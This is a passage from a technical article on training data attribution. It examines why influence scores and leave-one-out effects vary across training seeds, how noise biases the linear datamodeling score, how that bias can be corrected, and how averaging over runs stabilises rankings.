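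For the size of the dataset, Nguyen and colleagues varied the initial weights of the two-layer network and found no steady trend.

| MNIST training images | Mean p-value for leave-one-out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 |
| 60 | 0.421 |
| 90 | 0.714 |
| 120 | 0.675 |
| 150 | 0.331 |
| 180 | 0.374 |

The value was 0.761 with all 60,000 MNIST images and ten classes, based on a sample of 1,000 image pairs. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 0.543 and 0.692 for training sets of 100 to 600 images, again with no clear trend.

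Nguyen and colleagues suggest that noise first rises with dataset size because a larger dataset allows more combinations of images in a batch, and later falls because each image's effect becomes small. The explanation for the fall is incomplete, because a smaller effect lowers the p-value only if the noise shrinks even faster. The particular images in each sample may also have caused some of the rise and fall. The results support the claim that the effect of removing a single image is noisy in large datasets, but not that every increase in size adds noise.

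### The argument from disagreement

These causes bear on a common argument against attribution:

1. Two runs with the same data and method but different seeds give different rankings.
2. Each training example has one true influence on a given prediction, determined by the data and the training procedure.
3. At least one of the rankings must therefore be wrong.
4. Someone with a single run can't tell whether its ranking is the wrong one, and so shouldn't rely on it.

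How far the first premise holds depends on the method, as the MNIST tests showed.

The second premise is the weak point, and the third doesn't follow without it. Two trained models may really depend on different examples. One network may recognise antelopes by their horns and another by the grassland behind them, so different photographs would matter for each. Karthikeyan and Søgaard, who stress the instability of influence scores, accept that the scores should change if the model's prediction changes.

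This objection shows only that disagreement can be legitimate. To see how much of it is, split the run-specific noise in the earlier model of signal and noise into two parts:

$$I_{j,r}=s_j+m_{j,r}+u_{j,r}.$$

Here $m_{j,r}$ is a real dependence of run $r$ on example $j$ that other runs don't share, and $u_{j,r}$ is measurement error. Suppose the three terms are independent, with variances of 4 for the shared term, 3 for $m_{j,r}$ and 1 for $u_{j,r}$. Two runs then have an expected correlation of 4/8, or 0.50, and a method with no measurement error would raise it only to 4/7, or 0.57. If the variances were 4, 1 and 3, the correlation would still be 0.50, but a method with no measurement error would raise it to 4/5, or 0.80. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the disagreement between runs is measurement error.

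To test each run's ranking directly, researchers can remove data, repeat that same run, and check whether the ranking predicted the result. Repeating the attribution on one model isn't enough, because a deterministic method can repeat the same error.

### This model or the training procedure

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends choosing a quantity before judging how well a method estimates it. That quantity could be an example's effect on one particular model or its average effect across the models that the training procedure produces.

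Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why no method can fully answer the first question if the seed is left free. Let $f$ be the output of a newly trained model and $\hat f$ the prediction of an attribution method. The expected squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first term to zero. The second term is the variation between runs, which no function of the training data alone can predict.

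If an engineer wants to know why the network in use labelled an antelope as a deer, the list of influential training images only has to be right for that network, and a different list from another seed doesn't contradict it. But if the engineer plans to relabel the top ten images and train a new network with a new seed, the list has to hold across seeds, because the original network will no longer be in use.

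**Cleaning and selecting data** also require estimates of an example's influence across runs of the training procedure, since the purpose is to train new models. An example that harmed one run by chance isn't a good candidate for deletion.

How to set a price when **paying for data** depends on what the buyer is paying for. A price set before training has to reflect the example's expected value. Payment for a contribution to an existing product could be based on that one model, but then luck can affect the amount. Under ideal TracIn, the owner of photograph A in the worked example would earn four times as much as the owner of its near-duplicate B, only because the network saw A first.

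Data Shapley values an example by its average contribution across many subsets of the data. It normally measures the example's value to the training procedure, and its retraining-based versions give an example the same score for every model the procedure produces. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, regard this as a limitation and propose a version that measures an example's contribution within a single run.

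### Fixing the randomness

MAGIC makes the question about one model precise by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. The model's output is then a deterministic function $f(w)$ of the weights $w$ that training gives to the examples, with $w_j=1$ for an example that is present and $w_j=0$ for one that is absent. MAGIC approximates this function by a straight line around the full dataset:

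$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf{1})+\nabla_w f(\mathbf{1})^{\top}(w-\mathbf{1}).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If $f$ is the test loss, the predicted effect of removing $z_j$ is $-\partial f/\partial w_j$. The gradient $\nabla_w f$ is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole of training. The REPLAY algorithm computes it by working backwards from the final loss, reloading the model weights and batch at each step and adding up the effects of the example weights. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, a single metagradient gives predictions for every subset of the training data.

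Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same random choices, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. With 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than random guessing.

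The older methods often failed to predict what would happen in the run they were meant to describe, so real differences between models can't account for all the disagreement in their rankings. MAGIC shows that much better predictions for a single run are possible.

High accuracy within a run doesn't imply agreement between runs. If two runs depend on different examples, MAGIC should rank those examples differently. Comparing its rankings across seeds would be a good way to measure how much of the disagreement reflects real differences between the runs, but the published tests keep the seed fixed. Even with an LDS of 0.96, examples with nearly equal influence could swap places at the top of a list. Averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds would show how the training procedure responds on average to changes in the data, but that average doesn't determine how any one model would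 respond.

The method needs a separate metagradient for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, this takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU. That is much faster than TRAK, but the total time grows with each additional image. The method also becomes less accurate as researchers remove more data, because its straight-line approximation gets worse.

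Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the output predictably. Standard training often needs adjusting to achieve this. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then exclude the influence of data in those steps.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give two reasons why fixing the seed may not be enough for methods other than MAGIC. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in the data may lead to a very different solution even with the same seed. Deleting an example can also shift every later example to a different batch. MAGIC's smoothness requirement addresses the first problem, and it avoids the second by keeping the batches the same and setting the deleted example's weight to zero.

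Their pruning experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that influence-function scores from a single run contain a good deal of error. They removed 5,000 training images and retrained each network with its original seed. Choosing the images by scores averaged over ten seeds improved accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed. If the seed-specific part of the scores had mostly reflected real differences in influence, choosing separately should have worked better.

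### The local question behind influence functions

Influence functions may be inaccurate about retraining and still accurate about something else. Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe a change near the trained weights, while retraining starts again from the initial weights.
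- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- The non-convergence gap exists because engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Some of the change after retraining then reflects further training rather than the missing example.
- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
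- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

In their experiments, the first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues call these gaps rather than errors because they come from asking a different question. They define that question with the proximal Bregman response function, which finds the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon L(z_j;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

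The trained weights are $\theta^s$, and $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to removing one example. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the current model, where $D_i$ measures the change on example $i$. The second term raises the loss on $z_j$, and the third keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$. Together, they describe how this network would change if it had to unlearn one example while otherwise staying as similar as possible.

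The table shows rank correlations between the effects that influence functions predicted and three kinds of measured effect on MNIST. The cold-start runs used the original initial weights, so a new seed can't explain their poor match with the predictions.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Continued training from the trained weights | Local response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
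| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 random examples for each network, so the individual correlations are imprecise. Still, the match with the local response function is clearly better for every network.

On this reading, influence functions can be accurate for each of two networks and still rank the examples differently, because each ranking describes behaviour near one set of weights. The formula gives no reason to expect agreement between seeds beyond what the networks have in common. Changing the damping also changes the quantity being estimated, through the last term, so the sensitivity to damping that Karthikeyan and Søgaard observed isn't purely noise. But this defence doesn't help someone who wants to know how retraining without an example would change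 the model.

Schioppa and colleagues found that the local answer also remains valid for only a limited number of training steps. They slightly reduced the weight of single training examples, continued training from a checkpoint with the same batches, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones. For BERT, a language model, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was lower from the start and also declined. The correlations fell because the distance between the model weights of the original and altered runs grew roughly exponentially as training continued.

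If influence scores can lose their predictive power within a single run after such a small change, we can't assume that scores from one seed will predict the effect of removing data under another seed. Any agreement between seeds has to come from patterns in the data that both networks learned.

An influence ranking that holds only for the existing model and a few training steps can still be enough to correct an error. Schioppa and colleagues took up to 50 influential examples for a wrong prediction, gave them the label they wanted for the test example, and trained the existing model on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT on film-review sentiment, this corrected errors much more reliably than relabelling random examples with the same original label. With the ResNet, the success rate was only about 2% higher. The correction applies to the existing model, so it doesn't require another seed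 to produce the same list.

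## Stable scores and unstable removal effects

An engineer who plans to change the data and retrain needs a list of examples that stays the same across seeds, and removing those examples has to change the output. A score is reliable if it repeats across training runs, and valid if it predicts the effect of removal.

A ranking can be reliable without being a valid measure of influence. Ranking the training images by brightness gives the same order for every seed, so its reliability is 1. But there is no reason to expect removing the ten brightest images to affect the prediction for a particular antelope photograph more than removing any other ten.

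The model of signal and noise connects the two properties. Let $v_j$ be the removal effect of example $j$, averaged over runs. If the noise in the scores is unrelated to $v_j$, then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(I_{j,r},\,v_j)=\sqrt{R}\;\mathrm{Corr}(s_j,\,v_j),$$

where $R$ is the reliability of a single run and $s_j$ the expected influence. Reliability therefore sets a ceiling on validity. Scores with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate with the average removal effect at more than 0.71. For brightness the ceiling is 1, but the correlation on the right is about zero. The ceiling doesn't apply to predictions about one particular run, because scores that differ between seeds may still be right for each of them.

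Real attribution methods, like brightness, can give stable rankings that poorly predict the effect of removal. In the tests on a small tabular model, TracIn and TRAK gave fairly stable rankings, but removing their top-ranked tasks had little more effect than removing random ones.

### Noise in leave-one-out effects

Nguyen and colleagues compared the stability of influence scores with the stability of the leave-one-out effects the scores are meant to predict. They used small datasets so they could examine every pair of a training image and a test image. The 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits gave 135,000 pairs, and the 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10 gave 250,000.

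As in the comparison of model sizes, each condition had 50 models, five checkpoints from each of ten runs. Images were left out by setting their loss to zero, which removes their effect on training but keeps the batches unchanged. The two-layer convolutional networks classified about 97% of the MNIST test images correctly, but only 38% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

The table gives the mean p-values from their t-test, which they applied to both influence scores and leave-one-out effects. Higher values mean more noise relative to signal.

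| Data and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batch composition | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch composition | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The paper's appendix gives higher values for most of the last row, including 0.623 for leave-one-out.

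Grad-Cos had by far the lowest p-values when the initial weights changed. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence and warn against methods that are much more stable than the effect they estimate. The warning is reasonable, but stability alone doesn't prove that Grad-Cos is wrong. A single leave-one-out measurement is a noisy estimate of an average effect, which a good method could in principle estimate more precisely.

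A low p-value doesn't imply a stable ranking either. The test only detects whether a pair's average score differs from zero, and brightness would pass easily. Since Grad-Cos ignores the length of gradients, its scores may always be positive for images of the same digit and negative for the others. Nearly every pair would then pass, even if the order within each digit were random. This would fit the tests by Karthikeyan and Søgaard, where the top of the Grad-Cos ranking was unstable.

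A more direct test of validity compares a method's average score for each pair with the average leave-one-out effect. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between the two for any method they tested. The scores did correlate with the change in test loss after one additional training step on the image. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions describe a local change to an existing model rather than the result of retraining.

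The methods were better at indicating how much a pair's effect varied. For every method except Grad-Cos, the standard deviation of a pair's scores correlated well with the standard deviation of its leave-one-out effects. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the methods and leave-one-out tend to identify the same pairs as stable, but they also report that this does not hold when stability is judged by p-values. Both results are possible because a pair with a small standard deviation can still have a high p-value if its average effect is even smaller.

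### Problems with the t-test

The test treats measurements from the same runs as if they were independent. For each pair of images, it subtracts the test loss of each of the 50 full models from that of each of the 50 reduced models, which gives 2,500 differences. If $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$ are the variances of the loss among the full and the reduced models, the test uses the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2+s_b^2}{2{,}500}}.$$

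This would be correct for 2,500 independent differences. But there are only 50 models of each kind, so the denominator should be 50 even if all of them were independent, and the standard error is about seven times too small. The five checkpoints from each run also resemble each other. If they were identical, there would be only ten independent models of each kind, and the standard error would be about 16 times too small.

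This error makes the p-values too low. If the full and reduced models had nothing in common, an image with no effect would pass the usual 5% threshold 78% to 90% of the time.

Ignoring the shared seeds has the opposite effect, because much of the seed-to-seed variation should cancel when a full model is compared with its matching reduced model. If the losses of matched models have a correlation of $c$ across seeds, the true variance of the average difference is $1-c$ times the variance calculated by ignoring the shared seeds. The two errors cancel at $c = 0.98$ if checkpoints are independent and at $c = 0.996$ if they are identical. If the correlation is higher than the value at which they cancel, the p-values are too high.

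Averages above 0.5, such as 0.692 for CIFAR-10, suggest that this happens for many pairs. The software may also have calculated the standard error differently from the printed formula.

The errors also make it hard to compare leave-one-out with the estimators. Grad-Dot needs no reduced model, so it gives 50 scores for each pair, while leave-one-out gives 2,500 differences. Treating those 50 scores as independent would make the standard error at most about 2.2 times too small. Comparing Grad-Dot with Grad-Cos is more trustworthy because both have the same number of scores from the same models.

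A better test would average the loss difference over the five checkpoints for each seed, then apply a paired t-test to the ten averages. This would account for the shared seeds and avoid counting similar checkpoints as separate evidence.

### Pairs with little noise

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose leave-one-out effect is large compared with its variation between runs. Such pairs were usually a minority. They appeared in every experiment with convolutional networks, but the vision transformer had practically none. They were more common when the initial weights were fixed across runs.

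When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of at most 0.05, the rank correlation between average scores and average leave-one-out effects rose on both datasets but stayed weak. Noise in the leave-one-out effects may therefore explain part of the mismatch, but probably not all.

The advice is sound but difficult to follow, because finding the low-noise pairs requires measuring the leave-one-out effects by retraining. That takes 1,510 training runs for the 150 MNIST images and 5,010 for the 500 CIFAR-10 images.

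Selecting pairs by p-value also creates false positives. Even with a well-calibrated test, about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs would pass the 5% threshold if no image had any effect. Pairs that pass partly by luck tend to have overestimated effects, so they need confirmation from new runs.

### The linear datamodeling score

Most recent work tests attribution by removing many examples at once. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. For a test example $z$, they draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each usually half its size. The method's prediction for a model trained on subset $S$ is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

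$$G(S)=\sum_{j\in S} I(z_j,z).$$

They then train models on each subset and measure the actual output for $z$, such as the log-odds of the correct label. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets. Their standard procedure trains five models on each of 100 subsets and averages the LDS over 2,000 test examples, using the same 500 models for every example.

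Ranking by brightness would have an LDS of about zero, since knowing which half of the dataset is slightly brighter doesn't help predict the output. Averaging over five seeds also makes the score a test of predictions about the training procedure, whereas MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 came from tests with a fixed seed.

The LDS doesn't test the top of the list separately. Thousands of middling examples contribute to each sum, so a method could predict the sums well even if its top ten were poor. *LoRIF* (2026), which compresses stored gradients to make attribution more efficient, compares the LDS of several methods on GPT-2 with a second test, in which the existing model takes an extra training step on each method's highest-ranked examples. Methods with a higher LDS generally did better on this test too, with the exception of representation similarity. This provides some reassurance, but the test measures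 the effect of more training on the top examples, which may differ from the effect of removing them.

### How retraining noise lowers the score

Random variation in retraining lowers the LDS even when a method's predictions are perfect. Let $F(S)$ be the average output over all models that training on $S$ could produce. One retrained model gives

$$f(S)=F(S)+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. If researchers average $K$ retrained models, the noise doesn't change the covariance with the predictions, provided the seeds used for retraining are independent of those used for attribution. But it does increase the variance of the measured outputs:

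$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K}.$$

Here $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. The observed correlation is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Adding more subsets makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Only more seeds per subset or a correction can do that.

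Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured $\lambda$ in three common tests: ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, BERT fine-tuned on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles). The table gives the median $\lambda$ over test examples. The other columns give the share of the true correlation that a test would find with different numbers of seeds, calculated from the formula.

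| Test | Median $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 61% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99.5% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

For a CIFAR-10 example with the median $\lambda$, a method with a true correlation of 0.40 would score about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.19 with one. Even perfect predictions would score only 0.77 with five seeds. A low score on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects both the method's errors and noise in the test. Noise makes little difference on QNLI.

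The language tests are probably less noisy partly because their runs start from the same pretrained weights, while each ResNet-9 starts from new random weights. But the tests also differ in their data and in the output they measure.

The noise has less effect on comparisons between methods evaluated on the same retrained models, because it lowers every method's correlation by the same factor for a given test example. The bias matters more when comparing scores from papers that use different numbers of seeds per subset, such as one and five, or scores on different datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and QNLI.

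The formula also helps to interpret the near-zero correlation with leave-one-out effects in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. If the correlation of those effects between runs is about 0.037, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard found on MNIST, then $\lambda$ is about 26, and even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.53 with an average over ten runs. With their CoMNIST figure of 0.004, a perfect method's correlation would be about 0.20. The near-zero correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the methods than it first appears.

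### Correcting for the noise

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it instead of averaging it away. They train at least two models on each subset and calculate how much the outputs vary within subsets. The average of these variances, $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, gives the corrected signal variance

$$\hat\sigma_F^2=\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)-\frac{\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K},$$

which replaces $\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)$ in the correlation. Suppose there are two seeds per subset, the subset averages have a variance of 2.7, and the variance within subsets is 3.4. Half of 3.4 is noise left in the averages, so the signal variance is 1.0. An observed correlation of 0.24 then becomes $0.24\times\sqrt{2.7}$, or 0.39.

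Two seeds per subset can be enough because the noise estimate pools all the subsets. With a budget of 200 models, researchers can test 100 subsets if they use the correction with two seeds, but only 40 if they average five seeds. Vary and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ retrained models. Their bound for averaging without a correction is $1/N^{1/3}$, even with the best choice of seeds per subset. If the errors follow these rates, halving the error takes four times as many models with the correction and eight times as many without it.

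On CIFAR-10, a correction using two seeds left much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without one. Vary and colleagues also used two seeds to predict the usual five-seed score, which lets researchers compare new results with published ones. The prediction was as accurate as averaging five seeds and required 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrained models. This reduction applies to reproducing the usual five-seed score, including its bias.

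The derivation uses Pearson's correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert between them by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. In 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the average difference between the scores and the values implied by this assumption stayed below 0.006.

They also corrected a bias that comes from using a limited number of subsets. The expected rank correlation from $M$ subsets differs from the true value $\rho$ by

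$$\frac{3(\tau_K-\rho)}{M+1},$$

where $\tau_K$ is Kendall's correlation, which counts how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. If the data are normal and $\rho$ is 0.40, then $\tau_K$ is 0.27. The score is then too low by about 0.076 with four subsets, but by only 0.004 with 100. In the standard procedure on CIFAR-10, this bias is much smaller than the one from retraining noise. It matters when researchers try to save computation by using few subsets. After correcting it, Vary and colleagues needed only 32 subsets to match the accuracy of the ordinary estimate with 96.

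### Removing half the data and removing one example

Random halves of the data give a much stronger signal than single removals because many small effects add up. Suppose each example adds a fixed amount to the output, and these amounts have an average near zero and a standard deviation of $\omega$ across the training set. Removing one example typically changes the output by about $\omega$. Between random halves of $n$ examples, the variance of the output is approximately

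$$\sigma_F^2\approx\frac{n}{4}\,\omega^2.$$

With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about $112\,\omega$, so the signal is about 112 times stronger, while the retraining noise is roughly the same.

The measured $\lambda$ of 3.43 implies a noise variance of $3.43\times12{,}500\,\omega^2$, or about $43{,}000\,\omega^2$. If a full and a reduced model have unrelated seeds, the difference between their outputs has twice this variance. Estimating a typical example's removal effect with a standard error as large as the effect itself would then take roughly 86,000 pairs of models. If the two models share a seed and this makes their outputs correlate at 0.9, it would take roughly 8,600 pairs.

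The effect of an unusually influential example is much easier to measure. If it is 20 times the typical size, the number of pairs needed falls by a factor of 400, to about 210 with unrelated seeds. This is consistent with the finding that reliable effects exist but are uncommon. The calculation assumes that effects add up and that training on half the data is about as noisy as training on all of it, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

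Studies that measure the effect of removing a single example use many training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a correlation in leave-one-out effects only with very many seeds, and it was near zero with few. *LoRIF* includes a leave-one-out test on a small GPT-2 model with 50 removals and 50 paired seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) show in *Datamodels* that the effects of removing groups much smaller than half the dataset can be predictable. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which training images are present. Its coefficients serve as influence scores for the training procedure, because the fit covers many seeds.

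They then tested whether the formula could predict the effect of removing selected groups of 10 to 1,280 images. Some groups contained the images with the highest or lowest coefficients, and others came from methods such as TracIn. Across test images and groups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98. The correlation is high partly because it combines groups of very different sizes, and removing 1,280 influential images will nearly always have a larger effect than removing ten. This result doesn't show that the method can order ten-image groups equally well.

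Ilyas and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given test image on average. Removing at most 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the 300 test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of them. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the test images.

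An engineer could test a list of influential images by removing all of them from the training set and retraining with several seeds. If the average output changes much more than it does after removing random groups of the same size, the list has some validity. This test can work even when each image's effect is too small to measure, but it doesn't show that the images are ranked in the right order.

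### When the textbook correction fails

Subtracting noise works well only when enough signal remains. For CIFAR-10, the average of two seeds has a reliability of $1/(1+3.43/2)$, or 0.37, and hundreds of subsets are available to estimate it. For some test examples the signal may still be weak, and the subtraction could leave a variance near or below zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues therefore don't let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation.

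Li and Ni show what can happen without such a limit. When both measurements are noisy, the textbook correction, which Spearman proposed in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of both estimated reliabilities:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\rho_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\hat R_X\,\hat R_Y}}.$$

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, the corrected value is 0.61. But if sampling error lowers the estimate of the second reliability to 0.02, the corrected value is 2.74, which is impossible for a correlation.

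Li and Ni applied the formula to two measures of how difficult training images are. They averaged each measure over two seeds and calculated the correlation within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which have about 500 images each. The corrected correlation was above one in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

Using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve the problem. The chance that an estimated reliability falls in a narrow interval just above zero is roughly proportional to the width of the interval, but the squared correction grows as one over the estimate. Averaging over all possible estimates $t$ near zero gives an integral of the form

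$$\int_0^{\delta}\frac{c}{t}\,dt=\infty,$$

so the expected squared error is infinite. In practice, this matters when there are few examples and reliability is low. With many examples and a reliability clearly above zero, such estimates become extremely unlikely.

Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when a significance test shows that both reliabilities are above zero. The formula then uses the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. If either reliability fails the test, researchers report the original correlation and say that it is uncorrected. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

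In simulations with 500 examples and a reliability of 0.2, this rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 examples, it applied no correction 87% of the time, so its error was about the same as with no correction. The rule can also be too conservative. When the true correlation was 0.8 and there were only 50 examples, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for an alternative that sets a minimum reliability by simulation.

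Separate seeds are still useful because errors shared within a run can make two difficulty measures look more closely related than they are. When both measures came from the same run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. Li and Ni therefore took each measure from a different seed and estimated the reliabilities from two others. With all 50,000 training images, their rule raised the correlation between the measures from 0.64 to 0.88. Other estimates ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

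The textbook correction for noise is risky for leave-one-out effects. Suppose an influence score has a correlation of 0.05 with the leave-one-out effects from one run. If the reliability of those effects is 0.037, as the agreement on MNIST suggests, correcting for noise in the effects alone raises the correlation to 0.26. If the reliability is 0.004, as on CoMNIST, the corrected correlation is 0.79, which makes a method with almost no demonstrated validity look excellent. With four seeds and about 1,000 training images, the MNIST reliability would pass Li and Ni's significance test but the CoMNIST reliability would fail, so the CoMNIST correlation would stay uncorrected at 0.05.

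## Averaging over runs and checkpoints

A correction for noise changes an estimated correlation but leaves the ranking as unstable as before. To stabilise the ranking itself, researchers can average each example's influence score over several training runs. The average estimates the expected influence, $s_j=\mathbb{E}_r\big[I(z_j,z;\,r)\big]$. Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed in 2021 that anyone who removes data because of its influence scores, for example to get rid of an unwanted bias, should use this mean and not the scores from a single model. The procedure has four steps:

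1. Train $K$ models on the same data, each with its own initial weights and data order.
2. On each model, score every training example for the test example $z$.
3. Average the $K$ scores of each training example.
4. Sort the training examples by their averages.

Because the sorting comes last, an example that falls just below the cut-off in every run can still make the final list. It would be lost if researchers sorted each run first and kept only the examples common to all $K$ lists.

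### How many runs a ranking needs

In the model of signal and noise, each run's score is the shared value $s_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the runs are independent, averaging $K$ of them divides the noise variance by $K$ and leaves the shared values alone. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$R_K=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom by $K$ and dividing both by $\tau^2+\sigma^2$ expresses this through the reliability of a single run, $R_1$:

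$$R_K=\frac{K R_1}{1+(K-1)R_1}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published it in 1910, and it tells test designers how much more reliable an examination becomes when they add questions. Li and Ni apply it to scores of training examples, with training runs in place of questions. Solving for the number of runs gives

$$K=\frac{R_K(1-R_1)}{R_1(1-R_K)}.$$

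If a single run has a reliability of 0.2 and the target is 0.9, then $K=(0.9\times0.8)/(0.2\times0.1)=36$. The table gives the number of runs for other cases, rounded up.

| Reliability of one run | Runs for 0.80 | Runs for 0.90 | Runs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 171 | 361 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 36 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last few points of reliability are the most expensive. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about twice as many runs in every row.

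Li and Ni used eight seeds to estimate the single-run reliability of two measures of how difficult CIFAR-100 images are, and got 0.58 and 0.84. By the formula, the first measure needs 14 runs to reach 0.95 and the second needs four. Researchers therefore have to work out the number of runs for each kind of score, and two or three pilot runs are often enough for a rough estimate.

High reliability still leaves some turnover at the top of the list. If the scores are normally distributed, raising the reliability from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the expected overlap of the top tenth from about 17% to about 69%. The 69% is the overlap between two averaged rankings that both contain some noise. It understates how good each one is, since each shares about 78% of its top tenth with the ranking by true expected influence.

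### Two sets of 20 models

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested the idea on their two small image tasks. They trained two separate sets of 20 models, averaged the scores within each set, and compared the two resulting rankings for each of 200 test images. The table compares the overlap between the top tenths of these rankings with the overlap for pairs of single models that differed in both initial weights and data order.

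| Method | MNIST, single runs | MNIST, 20-run averages | CoMNIST, single runs | CoMNIST, 20-run averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17.5% | 25.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Influence functions | 28.9% | 28.9% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 21.9% | 18.6% | 23.2% | 38.4% |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 62.4% | 81.7% | 61.2% | 83.0% |
| Representer points | 67.5% | 93.5% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
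| Grad-Dot | 57.8% | 87.3% | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Grad-Cos | 62.2% | 89.4% | 35.2% | 62.1% |

Averaging helped the last four methods greatly. For representer points on MNIST, the top-100 lists from two single runs differed in 32 or 33 images, while the lists from two averages differed in six or seven. Someone inspecting the images by hand could rely on most of an averaged list.

Leave-one-out on CoMNIST stayed at the chance level of 10%. Its single-run correlation was 0.004, for which the formula gives about 2,240 runs to reach a reliability of 0.9. Each run on about 800 images takes about 800 trainings, so the total would be about 1.8 million trainings. The true correlation may also be zero, in which case no number of runs would be enough. Karthikeyan and Søgaard warn that a small sample gives a noisy estimate of the expected leave-one-out effect.

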